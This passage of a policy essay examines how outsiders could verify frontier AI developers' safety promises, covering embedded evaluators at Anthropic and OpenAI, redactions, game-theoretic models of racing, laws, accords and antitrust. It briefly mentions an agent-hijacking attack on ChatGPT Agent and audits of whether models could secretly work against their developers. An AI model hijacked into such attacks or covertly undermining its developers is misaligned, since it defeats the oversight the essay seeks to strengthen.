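Anthropic's wait is harder still to check, because safety work is exempt and the checker has to judge what each use of the model was for. Imagine that staff and agents use the model 100,000 times during the 14 days, and that 100 of those uses break the rule. If the checker reads n uses chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is approximately:

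1 − 0.999^n

Reading 300 uses gives a 26 percent chance, and reading 3,000 gives 95 percent. Six people who each read 50 a day would need ten working days, the whole wait, to read 3,000. Software could pick out suspicious cases, but then the checker has to trust the software. For example, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outsiders who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

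### Risk reports, outside tests and audits

A developer's own risk report can address all four points, but readers have to trust the company's account. An outside review gives them a check on it. For its review of a pilot report in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Reviewers can also disagree with the company. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. Still, reviewers can find weak arguments more easily than missing facts, because the company supplies most of the evidence.

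Outsiders can also test a model before its release, using their own methods. OpenAI has given them early versions of its models since GPT-4. Given enough time, they can check whether the developer's own scores are about right. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, and METR warned that testing before release is not enough on its own. Testing only before release also misses models that the company uses only internally. METR avoided this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which companies shared their most capable internal models at the time, whether or not they planned to release them. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

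Government testers can contribute expertise in national security. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. A checker who only confirmed that the protections were switched on would have missed this attack.

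CAISI and its British counterpart got their access through voluntary agreements. In June 2026 OpenAI said it would let federal agencies assess its frontier models before release. That framework is voluntary too, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order* (2026). Testing a model also can't show whether the company kept a promise about how its own staff would use it.

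An auditor can check whether a company kept its written promises by comparing them with its records, whether the company hired the auditor or a law required the audit. But each promise has to be definite enough that the records could show it was broken, and auditors usually arrive after the period they are examining has ended.

### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They would verify that the company was keeping its commitments, report incidents and assess training as well as finished models. He called this the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can observe a model as it is developed,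 follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff. In principle, they could check all four points in the table while there was still time to correct a failure.

Anthropic compares the independent evaluators working inside the company to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so the regulator sends people in to learn about them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect.

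The comparison with bank examiners fails mainly because evaluators of AI companies lack legal power. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice. The bank has to show them its records and can't send them away. An AI company chooses its evaluators, negotiates what they may see and can ignore what they recommend. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected to the comparison for this reason, arguing that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke.

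This difference makes publication far more important for AI than for banking. American examiners generally keep their reports on individual banks confidential. They don't need to publish them, because their agency can act on a problem without the public's help. Embedded evaluators can't order anyone to do anything, so they influence developers mainly by telling people what they found.

Banks also get more examiners than AI developers do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people are better than none but can't audit a frontier developer. He contrasted this with large banks, which have whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice.

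### METR's terms at Anthropic

Control over publication was a sticking point in the negotiations. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express based on unnamed sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The measures under discussion also included having company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and by 8 October its talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

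A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. Its six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work with other developers, though it says it will generally try to share the details where they really matter. The team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

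Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

These are good terms, and so far only METR has them. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier have more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

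### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the assessors' announcements describe much narrower work.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and approved staff |
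| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader study of OpenAI's monitors awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI decides whether to grant further access |
| Goodfire, a company that analyses the inside of models | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

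Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to that, although it includes at least one internal-only model and the models' raw chains of thought. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. By December, Nightingale's researchers were warning that the restrictions could leave Apollo without a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited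 Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

A more basic gap is that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo and Transluce may find out whether OpenAI's tests and safeguards are any good. But when OpenAI said in August that it had paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new controls, none of the four had the job of confirming the pause.

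The publication terms might also allow a broken promise to stay hidden. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, even though such a model accounted for most of the activity in the July attack. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company may also ask assessors to delay publication.

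Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved comes forward, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with that employee.

These rules make sense for protecting trade secrets, but they would discourage an employee from reporting that a manager had skipped a test. In October, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews. Mowshowitz says OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. He adds that the firings, whether or not they were justified, may make other staff more reluctant to talk.

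Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement. That right at least lets readers tell an assessor who found nothing wrong from one who wasn't allowed to look.

### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's study at Anthropic shows how much evidence redaction can remove. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR was free to publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

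METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz regretted that the missing parts included the analysis of what might slow progress.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. That is a serious reason, but a company could use it to justify hiding almost anything about its research.

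METR's staff saw the evidence, so the study let them check what Anthropic says about itself. Everyone else has to rely on METR's informed opinion, which is worth more than the company's word. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and they can't work out how another expert would have interpreted the same data.

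Redaction sometimes does less damage. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR counted five redactions and thought that revealing the passages wouldn't have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. Redaction also matters less when the question has a yes-or-no answer. An evaluator who has seen the full usage logs can say whether Anthropic observed its 14-day wait without publishing the logs. Redaction does much more harm to an estimate of research speed, which depends on how someone weighs many pieces of evidence. A second evaluator could see the same unredacted material and publish whether it agreed, and the company could release the material once it was too old to help a rival.

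METR's embedded team works under a separate agreement with a narrower right of redaction. How much narrower will depend on which categories of information can be redacted. Anthropic gives details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, but anyone judging the speed of its research would need those details.

### Who pays, and who can end the access

METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on private donors, foundations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it doesn't need a developer's fee to keep operating. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

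Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Anthropic's view that pooled or government funding would be better. If every developer paid into a pool, a critical report about one of them wouldn't put the evaluator's income at risk.

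Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to developers. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if its staff who deal with Anthropic were subject to the same rules. Few people understand frontier models, so some of these ties are hard to avoid. Using evaluators from several organisations would reduce the problem, as would moving them between companies, although developers worried about trade secrets will resist that.

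Even an evaluator with no such ties depends on the company for access, which Anthropic and OpenAI granted voluntarily. An evaluator that publishes something damaging may get a smaller pilot next time or lose it to someone else, and that risk could make it more cautious even if nobody threatens it. A fixed-term contract would help, particularly if the company had to give public reasons for ending it early. A law could take the decision about access away from the company altogether, and in November Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

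### Reporting a breach in time

An accurate finding can still arrive too late to affect anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low, so the delay probably did little harm. But if crossing the threshold had required a 14-day wait, that wait would have ended 99 days before the public learned that it might have been required.

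Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and any argument over redactions would take additional time. Transluce can also raise problems privately. It must first take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's full findings and could act quickly on a serious one, but if it didn't, the public might never know that it had been warned.

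An evaluator might have the right to publish a short notice within three days of confirming a breach, long before the full report comes out. The notice would state the promise, the date and whether the company had corrected the problem. Disclosing that staff used a new model for capabilities research on the fifth day of a waiting period would reveal almost nothing to a rival about how the model works. The company should get a day to point out errors, because a mistaken accusation would be hard to take back. METR asked developers in October to allow "timely" publication, but "timely", like "adequate", needs a numerical definition.

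On the first of every month, an evaluator could also publish a statement that it still has its agreed access and knows of no unreported breach. If the company ended that access or blocked a notice, the next statement wouldn't appear, and people would know to ask why.

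## Making the commitment hold among competitors

Even if outsiders can confirm that a developer kept its promise, the developer may lose customers to a rival that promised nothing. In the July 2026 joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to coordinate a slowdown across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

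Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI all signed, so people who direct research at competing companies agreed on why none of them would stop first. Signing required little of them, because the statement didn't commit anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing the arrangements voluntarily, before the government got involved.

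### Two developers deciding whether to hold back

In a hypothetical case, two developers must each choose whether to continue or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice, counting both its profits and the risk of catastrophe.

| | The other holds back | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| This developer holds back | 3 | 0 |
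| This developer continues | 2.5 | 2 |

Both would rather hold back together than race, because racing is more dangerous. The worst outcome is to hold back alone, since the developer loses business and the danger remains. If p is the probability that the other holds back, the two choices are worth on average:

holding back: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

continuing: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

A developer does better by holding back than by continuing only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will also hold back. A developer that is 75 percent sure will therefore continue, even though both would prefer joint restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and more trust between the developers is enough to solve it.

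Trust is no longer enough if continuing alone is worth 4 instead of 2.5. If the other developer holds back with probability p, continuing is worth 2 + 2p on average and holding back is worth 3p, which is always less. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the developers need a penalty for continuing. A penalty above 1 brings the value of continuing alone below 3, the value of holding back together, so it can sustain joint restraint once both expect it. A penalty above 2 also brings the value of continuing together from 2 to below 0, the value of holding back alone, so restraint is the best choice whatever the other does. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so.

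The right number for continuing alone depends on how valuable a lead is. A lead of a few months might bring in some extra customers, whom a rival could win back. Once AI does most AI research, the same lead might give the leader a permanent advantage. Measures that only build trust could work now but stop working as that point approaches.

Restraint is also harder with more competitors. Suppose there are five developers, and restraint fails if any one continues. In the stag hunt, each developer must be more than 80 percent sure that all four others will hold back. If the four decide independently, each must be about 95 percent likely to hold back, because 0.95^4 is about 0.81. One large company that refuses to take part can therefore undo an agreement among the rest.

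### Measures that change the numbers

Different policies change different entries in the table. These examples start from the stag hunt, where a developer needs to be 80 percent sure that its rival will cooperate. The size of each change is again invented.

| What changes | Effect on the numbers | Trust then needed |
|---|---|---|
| Large customers favour developers that hold back | Holding back alone rises from 0 to 1 | 67% |
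| Joint restraint produces useful safety research | Holding back together rises from 3 to 3.5 | 67% |
| Continuing carries an expected penalty of 0.5 | Continuing alone falls to 2, and racing to 1.5 | 60% |
| An incident convinces both that racing is more dangerous | Continuing alone falls to 2, and racing to 1 | 50% |

Embedded evaluators can raise p by helping a developer find out whether its rival is really holding back, but they don't change any of these entries. Regular public statements by evaluators could also raise p, provided that rivals believe them.

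A company also gives up less by holding back alone if the restriction is short. Anthropic can try a 14-day wait without an agreement because it loses at most 14 days of a new model's help with capabilities research. A long pause would leave it far more exposed to competitors. An escape clause such as OpenAI's also limits the loss by letting a company relax its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. But if every company has such a clause, one careless release can free all of them from their promises, so each has less reason to rely on the others.

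How well a penalty deters depends on both its size and the chance that a breach is detected. If the authorities detect only one breach in four, the penalty needed to sustain joint restraint in the prisoner's dilemma rises from above 1 to above 4. Better inspection can therefore deter as much as a larger fine. A penalty also has to be enforceable against the company that is tempted to continue, so American fines do little to deter a developer in China. Export controls on chips can still reduce what that developer gains by continuing alone.

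### What the laws and accords require

By December 2026, six instruments covered much of the frontier. In most of them, the developer chooses its own threshold and its own standard.

| Instrument | Threshold | Safety standard | Halt | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None | Four layers of controls and audits, with no pass mark | None | Nothing |
| Paris Call | None | Standards that national authorities set or recognise | A way to shut models down, but no rule for when | Nothing |
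| California's SB 53 | The developer's own | The developer's own | Only if the developer promised one | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer's own | The developer's own | Only if the developer promised one | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer's own | The developer's own | Only if the developer promised one | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
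| EU code of practice | The developer's own, but measurable | Risk that is acceptable by the developer's own criteria | No going ahead until the risk is acceptable | Fines under the EU's AI Act |

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers that each company should have: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls should cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, but the accord sets no capability level that triggers action.

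The companies also don't have to share an auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Two rivals could both comply even if one's auditor applied a far easier test. The newsletter AI Central argues that every company that signed already had all four layers, and that the accord asks for less than any of them had publicly demanded. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the worst a company faces for ignoring it is embarrassment.

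The accord could still build a little trust, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But some large companies stayed out. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

Microsoft signed the Paris Call on 9 November, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The texts also differ slightly. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas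 where results are urgent, but the Canadian version does not.

Developers that signed promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. These would be useful in an emergency, but the text doesn't specify what would oblige anyone to use them. The developers also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which could become a serious commitment where those standards are demanding. Their promise to support outside evaluation is weaker, because it applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be consistent with existing arrangements. A company could therefore give evaluators much the same access as before.

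Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta hadn't signed. Based on the arithmetic for five developers, the absence of two competitors as large as Google and Meta weakens the call more than the lack of a penalty does.

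*California SB 53* (2025) penalizes companies mostly for breaking promises they wrote themselves. It requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and how the company applies safeguards, but the law doesn't set a minimum for either. The state's attorney general can sue a company that promised to stop training at a certain threshold and carries on, but has no such promise to enforce if the company never made one.

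A developer can also withdraw a promise. After a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company that saw a rival moving ahead could therefore delete its pause commitment, resume training and explain the change weeks later. The law does little to discourage this kind of open withdrawal, though it does make breaking a promise secretly risky.

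The law also does less to build trust between rivals than one might expect from its reporting rules. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's yearly summary of incidents must be anonymous. There are good reasons for secrecy, but a company can't use a confidential report about its rival to decide whether to hold back. Another gap is that the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

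New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on companies' own frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If one point in the two-developer model were worth $1 billion, a $1 million fine would be a thousandth of the smallest penalty that could sustain joint restraint in the prisoner's dilemma.

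Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company with a vague safety framework could still pass such an audit easily.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the only one of the six that requires every developer it covers to hold back when risk is too high. Companies that sign it define risk levels by measurable capabilities, and they may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce the risk first, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. The companies choose the criteria themselves, so a company with lax criteria can still go ahead.

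Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The AI Act behind it binds any company that puts such a model on the European market, and allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, 3 percent would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times New York's maximum first fine. That would be large enough to change a company's decision if regulators were willing to impose it. The Act is aimed at models on the market, so it is a less certain remedy for a race between companies using internal models.

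### Antitrust law

If the leading developers tried to avoid all these gaps by agreeing privately not to pass a certain threshold until 2028, they might be breaking American antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a standard example is competitors agreeing to produce less or to delay production. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some kinds of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules, and Holland & Knight, an American law firm, later examined the problem.

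According to Holland & Knight, the outcome would depend largely on which of two tests a court used. Under the rule of reason, judges weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, so the companies could present their evidence about safety. Under the per se rule, the court treats an agreement as illegal without weighing its benefits and harms. This rule applies to bare agreements to restrict output, and the firm doubts that any safety argument would save one.

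In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their rule against competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could argue that the danger from AI is far greater, but they would be asking judges for the same kind of exception to antitrust law.

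An agreement's legal risk also depends on its wording and purpose. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow development with an agreement to fund joint safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it does little to solve the employees' problem, since each company could still race. A company could also decide alone to hold back, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. A public offer to stop if named rivals also stop is riskier, because officials might treat it as an invitation to form an illegal agreement.

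In the two-developer model, the threat of a lawsuit lowers the value of joint restraint. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. If the expected legal cost were more than 1, joint restraint would be worth less than the 2 that each developer gets from racing, and even companies that fully trusted each other would keep racing.

Government approval protects competitors from antitrust liability only if it has a legal basis. The oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it, but the Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. AI companies that agreed on a delay at one of their meetings under the White House Accord would also lack immunity, even with the president's signature on the accord.

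The simplest solution is a law or regulation that imposes the same limit on every developer. Companies would then be obeying the government rather than an agreement with one another, and they can generally lobby for such a law together without breaking antitrust rules. Congress could also create a safe harbour, meaning a defined set of activities that antitrust law doesn't punish. Holland & Knight thinks existing safe harbours, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give only partial protection. That act helps companies do research together, which is different from agreeing to delay their separate products.

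The Defense Production Act contains a closer model. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, with the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) involved. A similar arrangement for AI could let developers agree on capability thresholds, waiting periods and the evidence needed to end a waiting period. To avoid permitting a cartel, it should exclude agreements on prices, customers and wages, require an official at every meeting and expire unless Congress renews it.

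### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to benefit themselves instead of the public. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan. AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, calls the companies' safety campaign an attempt to build a moat of compliance costs that competitors can't afford. Ferguson would also help decide how the FTC treated an agreement to slow down, so the companies can't assume it would accept that their intentions are good.

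AI Central finds the six companies' motive in a line of the White House Accord, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did that, the six companies would have written the rules before anyone else had to obey them. Smaller developers would have to hire auditors and create committees that the leading companies already have.

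Who pays for a rule depends on whom it covers and whether the cost of compliance is fixed or grows with the business. The sincerity of the companies asking for the rule doesn't change this, even if, as their defenders can reply, the proposed limits mostly restrict those companies.

SB 53 exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from its framework requirement, and the legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Among the developers it covers, those just above the cut-off bear the heaviest burden relative to their revenue. A compliance team costing $20 million a year would take 3.3 percent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $600 million, but only 0.03 percent if it were $68 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A flat fine of $1 million also hurts the smaller company more. A fine set as a percentage of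 revenue would be fairer and would deter the largest developers better.

Monitoring is different because much of its cost grows with use. A company that runs ten times as many agents needs roughly ten times as much computing power to watch them. The charge is even weaker against Amodei's waiting period, which would mainly delay whichever company had just trained a significantly more capable model. Its competitors could use the time to catch up. Under a capability ceiling, they could fully match the leaders' capability, though the leaders would keep their customers and data centres.

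Developers that publish their weights have a stronger complaint. They can't monitor a copy that someone else is running, so even an impartial monitoring rule could prevent them from releasing a model. The Paris Call recognised both the value of open weights and the danger of "abliteration", or altering a model to remove its refusals. If a model could really help someone make a weapon, it is reasonable to stop its developer from publishing the weights, however small the company. There is little reason to stop the publication of less capable models. A capability threshold makes this distinction, unlike a licence required of every developer.

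The charge is most convincing about who writes the rules. In August 2026, the White House met leading AI companies to settle how it would oversee frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government didn't publish the resulting framework and that smaller developers objected. Because they weren't allowed to read the requirements, they couldn't prepare for them or check whether the large companies had shaped them in their own favour. To answer Sacks and Ferguson, a government should publish the rules in draft, let smaller developers help write them, and have an agency rather than a group of competitors set the thresholds.

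### China and checking across borders

No American law can stop a developer in China. As a first step toward addressing this, Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany and South Africa, said in September 2026 that UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). That would be a modest international if-then commitment, since crossing the threshold would lead to a meeting. On the same day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

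Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how AI diplomacy had already split between forums. Within about six weeks that summer, the G7 brought the heads of frontier companies to meet national leaders at Évian in France, and the UN gathered its 193 members in Geneva for a new dialogue on AI governance. China, which isn't in the G7, has generally preferred forums where it helps write the rules. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organisation.

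The Chinese government's official *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) includes the possibility that people lose control of AI. But the government still has reason to distrust a limit that American companies designed while they were ahead.

The form of the limit could ease that suspicion. If both countries froze all development at once, the United States would keep its lead. If they instead promised not to pass the same capability threshold without adequate safeguards, the United States would reach it first and have to stop first, while Chinese developers could continue until they reached it too. This should make a threshold easier than a freeze for China to accept, and harder for an American president who wants to keep the lead. Both countries would also have to measure capability in the same way, which even two companies in the same city have found difficult.

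Checking compliance would be harder still. Anthropic let METR's staff into its offices, but neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors the access to its best models that an employee has. From outside, a country can watch for large data centres under construction, estimate how much electricity they use, and count some of the chips that cross borders. None of this would show whether a finished data centre was serving customers or training a more capable model, so a breach of a 90-day waiting period would be almost impossible to detect.

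No court can fine a country that cheats, so the main penalty is that the other side resumes development. How well this works depends on how quickly the other side notices. Suppose two countries play the version of the game in which continuing alone is worth 4, once a month and without end. Each counts a month as worth 10 percent less than the month before it, because the near future matters more to it. If both always hold back, each gets a total of:

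3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30

A country that cheats gets 4 a month until the other notices after k months, and 2 a month from then on, when both are racing. Its total is:

40 − 20 × 0.9^k

| Months before the other side notices | Total from cheating | Total from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 | 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 30 |
| 6 | 29.4 | 30 |
| 7 | 30.4 | 30 |
| 12 | 34.4 | 30 |

With these numbers, the agreement holds if each side expects the other to detect cheating within six months, but not if it expects detection to take seven. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report appeared almost four months after the date it covered, even though the company cooperated. Inspectors could easily take twice as long if a government wanted to hide something from them.

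Six months may also be far too long to take to detect a breach. The calculation assumes that the honest country can still catch up when it discovers the breach. If the cheater used those months to automate its AI research and build a decisive lead, the threat to resume would be a very weak deterrent. Slow detection therefore does the most damage in the case where countries most need an agreement.

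Countries could detect violations faster if their first commitments covered things that outsiders can see. They might have to announce any data centre above a certain size before building it and let inspectors count the chips inside. Because construction takes at least four months, satellites could reveal an undeclared site before anyone trained a model there. The Paris Call adds a less demanding measure, under which governments would tell each other about serious incidents and early signs of serious harm. China and the United States could exchange such warnings without much trust, because each would want to know quickly if the other had lost control of a group of AI agents.

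## Were earlier commitments kept?

Inspectors and penalties matter most for promises that a company would rather not keep. Developers have been making if-then commitments since 2023, and some of the conditions have now come due. Five questions help to judge what the companies did:

1. Did the developer write the condition down beforehand?
2. Did the stated observation occur?
3. Did the stated action follow?
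4. Could outsiders tell?
5. Did the developer change the rule first?

The last question matters because a company can maintain a perfect compliance record by rewriting each promise shortly before having to act on it.

| Case | Written beforehand? | Observation occurred? | Action followed? | Could outsiders tell? | Rule changed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks promised in Seoul, 2024 | Yes, with a deadline | Yes, the deadline passed | Mostly, though often weakly | Yes | No |
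| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes | Yes, Anthropic couldn't rule out the capability | Yes | Partly | Partly, two requirements became looser |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, dropped in February 2026 | Yes | Not that anyone had shown | It never came due | Yes, Anthropic announced the change | Yes |
| "Dramatic acceleration" at Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Probably, or very nearly | Partly, and the policy no longer required much | Only through METR and share-sale filings | Yes |
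| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Apparently not | No observation specified | Leaders chose to act | Yes | No rule to change |
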